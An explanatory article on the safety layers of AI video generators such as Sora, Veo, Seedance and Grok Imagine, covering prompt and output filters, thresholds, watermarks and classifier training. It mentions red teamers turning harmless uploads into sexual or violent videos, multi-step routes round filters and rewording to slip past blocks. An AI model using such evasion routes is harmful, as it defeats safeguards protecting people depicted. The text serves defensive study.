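# Safety systems for AI video generators: filtering prompts and outputs, observing misuse, and releasing in stages

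## What is a text-to-video service, and how can it be misused?

A text-to-video service is an online product that generates short videos, usually with sound, from a written description called a prompt. The service runs a text-to-video model, a large neural network trained on captioned video. OpenAI, Google, ByteDance, xAI and Runway have offered such services to the public, and people use them for advertisements, film work, teaching material and jokes among friends. The services can also produce fake footage of real people, sexual abuse imagery and convincing scenes of events that never happened. Companies therefore add filters, upload limits, account rules and monitoring, which together make up a safety stack.

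### How a model turns noise into video

Most video models work by diffusion, which *Veo*, Google's technical report on its Veo 3 model, describes as the standard method for generating images, sound and video. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to a real clip and train the network to estimate the noise it must remove to recover the clip. They repeat this with a very large number of clips and with amounts of noise ranging from light grain to pure static. The trained network can then generate a video without a real clip to recover. It starts from static and removes a little of the noise, then repeats this on the result many times until a new video remains.

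The prompt steers each of these steps. During training, the network receives a caption with each noisy clip, so it learns which shapes, movements and sounds go with which words. When the network generates a video, the user's prompt takes the place of the caption. A model trained on detailed captions learns to follow detailed prompts, and Google used its Gemini language models to write captions for Veo's training clips at several levels of detail. Because the starting static is random, the same prompt can give a different video each time, and a prompt that produced a harmless clip once may produce a harmful one on the next attempt.

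For efficiency, the network works on a compressed version of the video instead of the pixels. Veo 3 compresses picture and sound separately, then removes the noise from both together. The first version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, divided the compressed video into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture over a short stretch of time, and processed them much as a language model processes pieces of text. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety document for that version, explains that the model had access to many frames at a time, which kept a person or object looking the same after it had briefly left the picture.

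Some systems generate video frame by frame rather than as a whole clip. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a model that does this in real time while the user steers it. The viewer can see the beginning before the end exists, so there is no finished clip to check before viewing starts.

### What users can submit

Text-to-video services can accept more than text. The first Sora also accepted images, which it could animate, and video clips, which it could extend or alter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the model card for a newer Google system, also lists audio as an input. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 accepts the most files of the three. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) gives the limits for one request as 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips. A prompt filter for Seedance may therefore have to check up to 50 files as well as the text,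 both separately and in combination.

Some tools edit footage the user already has. *Introducing Aleph 2.0 and Edit Studio* (2026) describes a Runway model that lets users alter clips of up to 30 seconds. Gemini Omni Flash can change what a person in an uploaded clip says, although Google DeepMind restricted that ability at launch while it studied how to offer it safely.

Sora 2 users could also put themselves in videos. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), a user made one short recording of their face and voice in the app, and the model could then place them in any scene. The recording was also used to check the user's identity, and the user decided who else could use the resulting "character" and could later withdraw permission. An uploaded photograph doesn't establish identity or consent, since anyone can upload a picture of anyone. OpenAI allowed the in-app recordings at launch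 but, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*, restricted video uploads and photorealistic images of people.

### The model and the product around it

A text-to-video service consists of a model, which is the trained network, and a product, which is everything else a user meets, such as the app, the account, the feed of other people's videos and the filters. Most safeguards belong to the product. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sora 2*, the longer version of its system card, that both generations of Sora might produce violent, sexual or terrorist material "absent mitigations". To block such material in Sora 2, the company ran separate detection systems over the video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts. Other protections were unrelated to generating video, so no change to the model could have provided them. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* lists limits on how long teenagers could scroll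 and a rule that adults could not start a conversation with them.

Developers build some protection into the model itself by filtering its training data. OpenAI removed the most explicit and violent material from Sora's training data, and Google filtered the videos and captions it used for Veo. A model trained on few examples of such material should be worse at generating it. But OpenAI's warning about unmitigated output applied to a model trained on filtered data, which suggests that filtering the training data is not enough on its own.

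The distinction matters because one model can appear in several products. In *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Oberoi (2026) reported that subscribers could use the latest Omni model in the Gemini app, and that free users could try some of its features in two other Google products, Flow and Google Vids. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* shows the same model on Runway's own service in November 2026, along with a version of Seedance. Each product can have its own account rules, upload limits and reporting tools. A test result for "Seedance" or "Omni" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which product the testers used and which filters were on. For instance, Google tested Veo 3's safety with the recommended filters on, so the results measure the model and its filters together.

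### The main harms

Google sorts the risks of Veo into deliberate misuse and failures that occur when the user meant no harm. Most of the public argument concerns deliberate misuse. In the best-known case, which *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* recounts, users of the social network X had xAI's Grok produce sexualised images of real people without their consent in late 2025. Several countries responded with investigations and bans. The practice continued after xAI had promised to address it. xAI's video generator, Grok Imagine, is part of X, so a user can make and publish a video in one place.

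Some of the Grok images showed children. Sexual content involving minors is a separate category because consent is irrelevant and the prohibition also covers children who do not exist. For example, OpenAI let Sora users generate cartoon or sketched children, but only in non-sexual content.

Impersonation is the use of someone's face or voice to make it appear that they said or did something. It becomes fraud when the aim is money, as when a fake clip shows a company director asking an employee for an urgent payment. In 2025, Google found that Veo 3 could turn a still image into "quite good" deepfakes, though they were worse than those from dedicated deepfake tools and harder to control, especially in speech. Newer models take a voice recording as input, so speech is probably easier to control now.

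A video can often deceive people about politics without showing anyone famous. OpenAI gives the example of a protest scene, which a film-maker could use legitimately but someone else could post as footage of a real event.

Text-to-video services can also be used to generate graphic violence. Researchers at Ekō, a group that campaigns on corporate accountability, opened teenage accounts on Sora 2 and generated videos of school shootings and self-harm, as they reported in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*. Successful attempts like these show that there was a gap in the safeguards, but not how large it was.

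An innocent prompt can also produce a harmful video, because prompts leave most of a scene open and the model has to fill in the rest. Google gives the example of "a video of a civil conflict", which a model could depict with soldiers at a roadblock or with extreme gore. The model can also fill these gaps with stereotypes. Google had Veo 3 generate 16 videos for each of 140 professions and found that it appeared to favour lighter skin when the prompt did not mention race.

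A filter can act only on the information it receives, so it helps to distinguish misuse that is visible in the video from misuse that depends on facts outside it.

| Harm | What the video can show | What depends on facts outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people without consent | Nudity or a sexual act | Whether the person exists and whether they agreed |
| Sexual content involving minors | Sexual content with someone who looks under 18 | Very little, except the age of a young-looking adult |
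| Impersonation and fraud | A recognisable face or voice | Permission, and what the sender tells the victim |
| Political deception | A candidate, a polling station, a crowd | Whether someone presents the scene as real |
| Graphic violence | Injury, blood, killing | Sometimes the purpose, such as fiction or teaching |
| Harmful output from an innocent prompt | Gore or sexual content | What the user asked for; for stereotypes, the pattern over many videos |

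The boundary between the columns is not perfectly sharp. Google gives the example of a caption that names an animal and a video of a person from a marginalised group, which are harmless separately but insulting together. A filter can catch the combination only if it receives both. Even a perfect filter would not prevent every harm that arises after a video leaves the service. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor advisable to prevent every piece of content that might become a problem in some context. It cited this dependence on context as a reason to invest in provenance signals, the watermarks and metadata that mark a video as AI-generated.

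### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A moderation classifier is a model that takes in a prompt, an image or a video and returns a score for how likely the content is to break a given rule. The score often runs from 0 to 1. The company chooses a threshold, and the service blocks whatever scores above it. Three figures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the filter catches.
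- Precision is the share of blocked items that really broke the rule.
- The false-block rate is the share of permitted items that the filter blocks by mistake.

Suppose a classifier for graphic violence screens 100 videos, 20 of which break the rule. The numbers below are invented, and only the threshold changes from row to row.

| Threshold | Violations blocked | Violations missed | Permitted videos blocked | Recall | Precision | False-block rate |
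|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 60% | 86% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 80% | 67% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 19 | 1 | 24 | 95% | 44% | 30% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks 24 videos, of which 16 are violations. Recall is 16 out of 20, precision is 16 out of 24, and the false-block rate is 8 out of 80. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches three more violations but blocks 16 more permitted videos. Raising it to 0.8 prevents six unjustified refusals but lets four more violent videos through. Only a better classifier can reduce both errors at once. Precision also depends on how common violations are among the videos tested.

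OpenAI tested its classifier for detecting under-18s on 4,974 pictures, of which 1,589 were realistic images of children. The classifier flagged 1,555 of those, for a recall of 97.86%. It flagged 1,921 pictures in total, so its precision was 80.95%. OpenAI did not state a false-block rate, but these counts give a rate of about 10.8%, since the classifier wrongly flagged 366 of the 3,385 other pictures. Of those wrong flags, 323 were for images of fictitious children, such as cartoon characters, which the rules allowed.

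A company sets the threshold by judging which error is worse, and it can set different thresholds for different content. For nudity, OpenAI set stricter thresholds for images that users uploaded to Sora than for text prompts, presumably because an uploaded photograph may well show a real person. It set even stricter ones for videos that it displayed to everyone in the Explore section. Google points out that a service that refused every request would never break a content rule but would also be useless. Its recall and false-block rate would both be 100%.

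### The products used as examples

The products below appear in order of release, with versions current in early December 2026.

- Sora, OpenAI, 9 December 2024. It made clips of up to 20 seconds from text, images or video.
- Veo 3, Google, May 2025. It generates video and sound together.
- Sora 2, OpenAI, 30 September 2025. It added synchronised sound and recorded likenesses, and came with a social app that OpenAI closed on 26 April 2026.
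- Gen-4.5, Runway, 1 December 2025. Runway (2025) still describes it as the company's most advanced video generation model.
- Gemini Omni Flash, Google, 19 May 2026. Nangia and Fortin (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, announced the next version on 27 August. The current one, which Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, introduced on 5 November, makes clips of up to 15 seconds.
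- Grok Imagine Video 1.5, xAI, 16 June 2026. xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) presents it as a model that animates images and generates the sound in the same pass. In November xAI's parent company, SpaceX, laid off about 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The tool remained open to users, with a few staff to keep it running, as the Chinese outlet 界面 reported in *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026).
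- Seedance 2.5, ByteDance, 31 July 2026. It makes clips of up to 30 seconds, which users can extend in further rounds. A faster and cheaper version, Seedance 2.5 Flash, reached Runway's service on 12 November.

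## What layers does a safety stack contain?

A user might upload a photograph of a neighbour and ask for doorbell-camera footage of the neighbour stealing a parcel. The clip would contain no nudity or gore, but it could ruin the neighbour's reputation if the user posted it in a local group chat. A typical safety stack has about ten layers that apply to such a request. Some are in place before the user types anything, and others become useful only after the clip has spread. The order below mostly follows Sora's, because OpenAI documented its stack more fully than its competitors did.

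### One request from start to finish

The first layer is training-data filtering. Runway, OpenAI and Google all filter their data, and Runway tries to exclude all sexual content, whether it shows adults or children. According to McDowell's *Our Approach to Child Safety* (2026), Runway does this with child-safety classifiers, moderation by language models, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Google also filtered Veo 3's data for personal information, according to its *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025).

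Adobe was more selective about its data sources. Adobe (2026) reported, in a summary required by the EU's AI Act, that it had used no web crawler for Firefly Video Model 2. It relied on licensed, newly filmed and synthetic footage, along with some material under permissive licences. Contributors had to supply releases where licensed content showed identifiable people. Adobe also scanned the data with classifiers and had human moderators check it.

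The effects of training-data filtering stay with the model wherever a company installs it, even in a product with no other checks. But filtering can do little to protect the neighbour, because it wouldn't remove ordinary footage of porches, parcels and people carrying boxes, and the neighbour's face comes from the user's photograph.

Next, the service checks who is asking. Sora accepted only adults, while Sora 2 accepted users from the age of 13 and applied stricter rules to those it believed were under 18. Account checks let a company treat the same prompt differently for different users and hold someone responsible for misuse. In January 2026, xAI restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, whose card details should in theory make them easier to identify after misuse (Fortune, 2026). However, card details don't show what a user will request, and an adult with a valid card can still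 make a video that falsely incriminates a neighbour.

The prompt filter then checks the text and the photograph. It can refuse a request before the service uses any computing power to generate a video. Illegal uploads should also be caught here, since possessing the file may be an offence regardless of what the model generates from it. OpenAI's Sora had a filter for misuse of likeness, which flagged prompts meant to show individuals in harmful or misleading ways. The neighbour request fits that description well, so Sora would probably have stopped it at this stage. A blander description of the same scene would be harder to catch.

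If the request passes, a language model may rewrite it. OpenAI used rewriting in Sora mainly to help users get better videos, but the rewrites also removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and responded to requests for the style of a living artist. With rewriting, the system can turn a forbidden request into a permitted one instead of refusing it. For example, a user who asks for a film star at a bus stop gets a video of a stranger there. Rewriting also makes a private person's name in the prompt less likely to produce that person's likeness, but it can't remove a face from an uploaded photograph.

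The model then generates the clip. Some developers, including Runway, also train the finished model to avoid certain kinds of content, and that training takes effect at this stage.

An output filter checks the generated video. OpenAI described Sora 2's output checks as a safeguard against users getting round the input checks. Output checks can also catch harmful content that nobody requested, such as gore in a video of a civil conflict. Runway normally checks a finished video before showing it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) reports that for live video, Runway checks frames while the user watches, stops the stream if it finds a violation, and checks the whole video before allowing a download. If a video shows a neighbour picking up a box, none of these checks can establish whether he is a thief.

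The service marks the clip as AI-generated (explained in the provenance section below). If the user publishes it on the service's feed, another filter determines whether strangers will see it. As with the first Sora, OpenAI set stricter thresholds for Sora 2's feed, and it tried to keep that feed suitable for teenagers whatever the viewer's age. A feed filter can therefore hold back a video that the user is allowed to make in private, but it has no effect on a clip that the user downloads and sends to a group chat.

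User reports can supply facts that no classifier can find in the video. For example, a neighbour falsely shown stealing in a clip knows that the theft never happened. But people can report a video only after they have seen it, and by then others may have seen it too. OpenAI partly solved this in Sora for people with a recorded likeness, or "character". They could see every video that included their character, even other users' unpublished drafts, and could delete or report it.

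Human reviewers handle reports and mistakes by the automated systems. At Runway, they also handle appeals against suspension. Runway staff check all flagged child-safety material by hand before reporting confirmed cases to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, to which the company sent 516 reports in 2025, according to McDowell. By contrast, AWS's *Amazon Nova Reel*, a service card from Amazon's cloud business for its video model, describes abuse detection as fully automated, with no human access to customers' prompts or videos. This protects business customers' privacy but means that no reviewer can catch abuse the software misses.

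The last layer is the account penalty, which responds to a user's pattern of requests. Each attempt may look minor on its own, but someone who rewords a request often enough may eventually get a clip through. Runway automatically suspends users who repeatedly trigger its moderation systems, and permanently bans anyone who violates its rule against sexual content involving children. Kling AI (2026), the video service of the Chinese company Kuaishou, has a wider range of penalties, from blocked generations through restricted features to permanent suspension without a refund. It also forbids banned users to open new accounts, which suggests that bans can be evaded. Both Kling and OpenAI's Sora gave users a way to contest a decision.

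Penalties are a poor substitute for the earlier layers. A suspension may prevent further images, but only after someone has already been harmed. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that when Grok users were making sexualised images of real people, X's first official response was to warn of suspensions and legal consequences, without announcing any change to Grok.

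### Leaving features out

A company can also protect people by withholding a feature or offering it only to some users. The most common such limit concerns uploads of real people. According to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026), when ByteDance brought Seedance 2.0 to its editing app, it barred users from making videos from images or clips containing real faces. Enforcing this rule requires software to recognise a face, which is much easier than judging whether a video would humiliate or defraud someone. The rule would have stopped the parcel video no matter how innocently the user had worded the prompt.

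Restrictions on uploading faces also affect everyone with a good reason to upload one. Artists who tested the first Sora told OpenAI that they valued this ability, so the company gave it to a subset of users, monitored them closely and excluded images of minors. By March 2026, OpenAI was letting Sora users animate photographs of family and friends if they attested that the people in them had consented. It applied stricter filters to these videos than to those made with characters, which makes sense because someone planning to misuse a photograph would presumably lie about consent.

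In February 2026 Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese media outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a picture of his face to ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and got back a video with a voice almost identical to his own. A filter on audio uploads would not have prevented this, because he had supplied no recording. The training data may have included Pan's published videos, but ByteDance has not disclosed what it used. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reports that the company responded by no longer accepting realistic photographs and videos of people as references. Two of its apps also began to require users to record their own face and voice before making an avatar.

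The recorded avatar, like Sora's characters, relies on opt-in consent, so nobody's likeness is available until that person takes a deliberate step. OpenAI also let people turn on stricter filters that limited major changes to their appearance or kept them out of embarrassing situations. xAI later introduced an opt-out setting that let users stop Grok from generating or altering images of them, according to The Hans India's *Grok Adds Safety Toggle to Curb Misuse of AI Image Features*. An opt-out protects only people who have heard of it and know where to find it, and the neighbour may never have used the service.

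Sora 2 launched without video-to-video generation, the ability to turn one video into another. Red teamers whom OpenAI had engaged to attack the first Sora's safeguards had found that they could turn harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deceptive videos, and that they could sometimes reach forbidden content in several steps when a single prompt failed. Without the feature, OpenAI did not have to build filters for all of these edits before launch. Google followed the same reasoning when it withheld speech editing from Gemini Omni Flash. Some limits also protect people by accident. Nova Reel produced no sound, so it could not imitate a voice, but Amazon presented this as a limitation of the model, not as a safeguard.

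OpenAI's limits for teenagers combined several of these measures. It applied stricter thresholds to users it believed were under 18, and even stricter ones to videos generated from uploads that seemed to show a minor. It also kept teenagers' profiles out of its recommendations to adults and let parents turn off direct messages. Most of these rules depend on knowing a user's age, which a teenager can misstate. OpenAI was still investing in age prediction when it released Sora 2.

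A limit placed on one product does not cover others. In January 2026, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and would refuse to generate such images where they were illegal, DW reported. Matthews (2026) noted that X had not mentioned the separate Grok website. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, could still make such edits there with Grok Imagine.

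### Why companies mark videos that they have allowed

Provenance signals can help after a clip like the parcel video has left the service, although they do not block anything. If a member of the group chat can show that a video generator made the footage, the accusation becomes much less credible. The signals can also help platforms, researchers and the police trace a video to the service that made it.

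The main ways to mark a video's origin are metadata, visible watermarks and invisible watermarks. C2PA metadata, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a signed record of origin attached to the file. A visible watermark shows viewers that the video is AI-generated. An invisible one, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern in the picture or sound that software can detect. OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could match a video or its sound to Sora's output, even if a user had removed every mark.

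Every kind of provenance mark can fail. Metadata can disappear when someone records the screen or a website converts the file, and a determined user can crop or cover a visible watermark. OpenAI let paying Sora users download videos without the visible watermark, leaving only the C2PA data, because artists said the watermark got in the way of their work. Invisible watermarks are sturdier, and CapCut expects its own to identify Seedance videos even after people have altered them on other platforms. However, people can only check for an invisible watermark if they have the detector and think to use it.

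Platforms can also ignore an intact mark. Adobe, a founder of an industry group that promotes C2PA, says platforms "can" display the credentials and names Meta and LinkedIn as recent adopters. Users of a platform that does not display them are no better informed. Widespread marking may make unmarked fakes more believable, if viewers come to expect a label on everything artificial. Labels are also almost irrelevant to some harms, such as sexual videos of real people, which are abusive even when everyone knows they are fake.

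Google rightly claimed only that SynthID could mitigate Veo 3's deepfakes "in part". Some platforms have added controls that don't need a watermark. YouTube's likeness detection looks for people's faces in videos others have uploaded, and the company was extending it to mobile devices and later to voices, according to *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026).

### What the companies disclose

The table compares five stacks, using OpenAI's system cards and its March 2026 account of Sora, Google's model cards, and Runway's safety pages. "Not disclosed" means these documents do not mention the layer, though the company may still have it.

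| Layer | Sora | Sora 2 | Veo 3 | Gemini Omni Flash | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Most explicit and violent material, some hate symbols | Yes, including explicit material | By area of risk; also unsafe captions and personal data | Yes, criteria not disclosed | Sexual content |
| Account and age checks | Adults only | 13 and over, stricter for teenagers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
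| Prompt filter | Classifiers, language model, blocklists | Classifiers, blocklists | "Production filtering", no detail | "Production filters", no detail | Classifiers, hash matching |
| Prompt rewriting | Names, brands, artists' styles | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Output filter | Classifiers, language model | Classifiers, reasoning monitor | As for prompts | As for prompts | Classifiers; can halt live video |
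| Provenance signals | C2PA, visible watermark, internal search | C2PA, visible watermark, internal search | SynthID | SynthID | C2PA |
| Feed filtering | Stricter thresholds | Stricter thresholds, suitable for teenagers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| User reports | Yes | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Human review | Yes | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Reports, appeals, flagged child-safety material |
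| Account penalties | Removal, bans | Removal, penalties | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Automatic suspension, permanent bans |
| Product limits | Uploads of people for some users only | No video-to-video at launch, opt-in likeness | Not disclosed | Speech editing withheld | Mentioned, no detail |

Google's cells are empty partly because its model cards describe only models, and Google wrote that it carries out further safety reviews for each application that uses Veo. A reader of the cards cannot tell whether "production filtering" applies to prompts, finished videos or both. Neither OpenAI nor Runway published its thresholds, and apart from Runway's rule on child sexual content, neither stated how many violations would cause a user to lose their account.

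Among the other companies, Amazon came closest to a full description. AWS explained that a request to Nova Reel passes through one set of filters before generation and another after it, and told customers they could not adjust the filters or turn them off. Amazon withdrew the model on 30 September 2026, according to AWS's *Nova Reel*.

ByteDance has described most of the layers for Seedance 2.0 in CapCut, including blocks on prompts and source material, a check before display, and human moderators, but it gave almost no technical detail. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. The Next Web (2026) called the new safeguards "substantive, at least on paper". Some of these safeguards responded to film studios' complaints about copyrighted characters. In August 2026, ByteDance and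 the studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association, jointly announced further protections for intellectual property on TikTok (Knapp, 2026, *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*).

Kuaishou's guidelines for Kling detail forbidden content and penalties but refer to the filters only as "technical review". Adobe has published far more about its training data than about its checks on prompts and outputs, which it mentions in a single sentence. Most public information about xAI's safety stack comes from press reports and from X's statements during the scandal over Grok. When Grok Imagine launched with a "spicy" mode in August 2025, PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported that it was unclear which safeguards the tool had.

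### How OpenAI's design has changed since Sora

The first Sora relied on many specialised parts, such as a general moderation classifier, a classifier for under-18s and lists of blocked words. It also had a customised version of GPT that could consider the prompt, uploads and output together, but OpenAI used it only for certain topics, such as deceptive content. Sora 2 gave model reasoning a larger role. Classifiers still checked prompts, but the generated video was checked by a reasoning monitor, a model trained to reason about content policies. OpenAI has since closed Sora but has continued to develop the same kind of stack for still images.

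OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) described a simpler arrangement. A language model first checks the request against the company's policies and can refuse it before it reaches the image system. If the request goes through, a single reasoning monitor examines the user's text and images, and later the finished picture. OpenAI also analyses the prompt and any uploaded image together to find malicious edits. The neighbour's case requires this combined check, because the photograph is harmless by itself and a prompt about a parcel thief could be the start of a short film.

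Using one monitor for both uploads and outputs should make decisions more consistent, and rule changes need to be made in fewer systems. It probably also makes the two checks more likely to fail together, because a monitor that misses a kind of abuse in an upload may well miss it in the output. The earlier policy check offers some protection, as long as it does not miss the same kinds of abuse.

The filters also matter more for sexual content than for hate or violence. When OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, most of the prompts about hate or violence led to harmless images without being blocked, but the system had to block the great majority of the sexual ones.

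OpenAI also uses the monitor's findings for account penalties, at least for biological misuse, where they help staff and automated systems identify users who keep trying. The provenance layer now includes Google's SynthID alongside the C2PA metadata. A video service could adopt the whole design, but its monitor would have to check hundreds of frames and a soundtrack instead of one picture.

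## How are filters on prompts and uploads built?

A prompt filter usually has much less to examine than an output filter, often just a few sentences and a photograph, but it has to judge a video that does not exist yet. For the first Sora, OpenAI combined word blocklists, hash matching, trained classifiers and a language model. These methods differ greatly in what they cost to run and what they miss.

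### Blocklists and hash matching

A blocklist contains words and phrases that the service rejects in prompts. Checking a prompt against the list takes a tiny fraction of a second and costs almost nothing. Staff can add a word as soon as they learn of a problem, and they can always tell why the filter refused a prompt. OpenAI compiled Sora's lists from its work on the DALL·E image generators, its own search for risks, and results from red teamers and early users.

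Blocklists ignore meaning. A list that includes "shoot" will block a request for a film crew shooting a wedding, but will accept a description of gunfire that uses none of the listed words. Misspellings and other languages cause similar gaps. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a newer kind of classifier, notes that fixed lists can't make judgements that depend on context. Blocklists work best for terms that have almost no legitimate use.

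Hash-matching software computes a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded file and looks for it in a database of codes for known child abuse images. Many such systems use hashes that change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The company needs only the codes, not the images. A match is strong evidence because someone has already confirmed what the original picture shows. OpenAI used Safer, a tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn, to check all images and videos uploaded to Sora. It rejected confirmed matches and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

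A database can't contain an image that nobody has found yet, such as one made with an AI generator that morning. OpenAI therefore also used a Thorn classifier to look for abuse images missing from the database. The classifier covers more material, but its results are predictions and can be wrong about images that no person has reviewed.

### Why text and images need a joint check

Suppose a pet-care website offers a video generator and bans videos of dogs eating chocolate, which is poisonous to them. A user uploads a photograph of a dog on a sofa and writes, "He eats the whole bar of chocolate." The photograph shows no chocolate and the sentence doesn't mention a dog, so an image filter and a text filter working separately would accept them, and the service would generate a forbidden video.

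One model needs to receive the picture and the text together, because combining the two results isn't enough. A filter that blocked every request with a dog in the picture and chocolate in the text would stop this video, but it would also stop "She puts the chocolate on a high shelf, where he can't reach it." To tell these requests apart, the filter has to predict what will happen to the dog.

Sora used a customised version of GPT for this kind of joint check. Generating a video took at least a few seconds, so the check could run during that time without making the user wait longer. But the service may already have used computing power on a video by the time the check rejects it.

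Chakrabarti and colleagues write that a call to a large language model often costs several cents, too much for a social network that makes billions of moderation decisions a day. They also consider anything that takes longer than a tenth of a second too slow for checking posts in real time. A video service can probably tolerate higher costs and longer delays, since it handles far fewer items and each one is already slow and expensive to make.

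Even a good prompt check can miss violations, because a prompt doesn't fully determine the output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of an image generator using 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The resulting images included 685 that broke the rules. The prompt check flagged the requests behind 529 of these (77%), and a separate check on the images flagged 598. The prompt check still caught 60 that the image check missed.

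When OpenAI repeated the test with the generator's "thinking" mode, the prompt check caught only 48% of the forbidden images. This mode produced far fewer forbidden images because it turns many harmful requests into safe pictures. Those it did produce probably came from prompts that looked more innocent.

### How a moderation classifier is made

A trained classifier is cheaper to run than a large language model and more flexible than a blocklist. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed public account of how a company built such a classifier. It describes the text classifier behind OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that lets developers check content for rule violations. Parts of the method are out of date, but the paper explains where a classifier's strengths and blind spots come from.

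The team began by writing the policy, which had five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), some with subcategories for severity. For instance, it separated hateful threats from derogatory stereotypes. It also allowed people to quote hate speech to comment on it. The finished classifier gave eight scores, one for each broad category and one for each of the three most severe subcategories.

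Annotators then labelled examples according to the policy. When the instructions were vague, annotators used their own judgement, and the inconsistent labels made the model less reliable. The team met regularly to discuss difficult cases and added examples to the instructions. To audit the labels in each category, auditors reviewed ten examples that annotators had marked as violations and ten that the classifier scored as likely violations. They didn't sample at random because most text is harmless and almost everyone labels it correctly.

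Some labels were still wrong. To find them, the team split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. They treated a label as suspect if the model disagreed with it. Auditors checked a sample of the suspect labels, and if more than 30% were wrong, annotators relabelled the whole group.

Some categories had very few examples to label, so the team used GPT-3, an earlier language model, to write more from templates that varied details such as the narrator, type of text and spelling quality. The team also used artificial examples to correct a bias. Early versions of the classifier had labeled the phrase "black women" as hateful, apparently because such words often appeared in hateful training examples. The team wrote pairs of sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object, such as a black blanket, to teach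 the classifier that neither the insult nor the group's name was enough by itself to make a sentence hateful.

Adding 69,000 of these curated examples raised the classifier's score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551. The score summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier would get 1. But when the team added a lot of generated text without checking the labels, the classifier got worse.

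Red teamers looked for errors that the test data had not revealed. They found that the "#" symbol raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The team also used software to find the words each decision depended on, by deleting words from an example until the classifier no longer flagged it. About 97% of the words it found were unsafe. Most of the others pointed to problems such as a reliance on punctuation or memorised training examples.

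The team started with a small GPT model already trained on a large body of text. They replaced its final layer with eight small networks, one for each score, and trained the model on the labelled examples. The team repeated the training as new data arrived.

The most valuable new data came from real users. Violations are so rare that a random sample contains few of them. Hateful threats, for example, made up only 0.017% of the prompts the team sampled. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine which examples people label next. The classifier scored a large batch of live traffic, with personal information masked. The team then drew some examples at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

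Markov and colleagues compared this method with random sampling in a three-round experiment. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 examples, and the team added about 2,000 of them to the training data.

| Category | Violations in random samples | Violations in active-learning samples | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 times |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 times |
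| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 times |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 times |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 times |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 times |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 times |

Live traffic helped so much because it differed from public datasets. OpenAI's users wrote much longer texts than the tweets and Wikipedia comments researchers usually collect. In another experiment, a classifier trained only on public data scored 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's own traffic. Adding the 69,000 artificial examples raised this to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled examples from live traffic raised it to 0.621. A company launching a new kind of service has no such traffic yet, so its filters may be at their weakest when the first users arrive.

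Finally, developers choose a threshold for each category by counting false positives and false negatives on labelled examples that were not used in training. Hateful threats and milder hate can have different thresholds even though one model scores both.

Only about 5% of the 2022 classifier's training examples were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested it in those languages. It also performed poorly on misspelled text. Even after the team corrected for bias, the word "gay" could raise the score for hate, and "her" could raise the score for sexual content.

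### What has replaced the 2022 method

According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, the Moderation API now uses a model derived from GPT-4o that checks images as well as text. Sora used the API's image-and-text classifier to check prompts and uploads. Other companies have trained their own classifiers. Ghadiyaram (2024), in *Foundations for Safe Generative Media*, reported that Runway's in-house visual classifier had 88% recall, compared with 79% for the best outside service the company had tested, and about half the false-positive rate. Runway wanted a classifier that worked on both real and AI-generated footage, and one designed for ordinary photographs may not.

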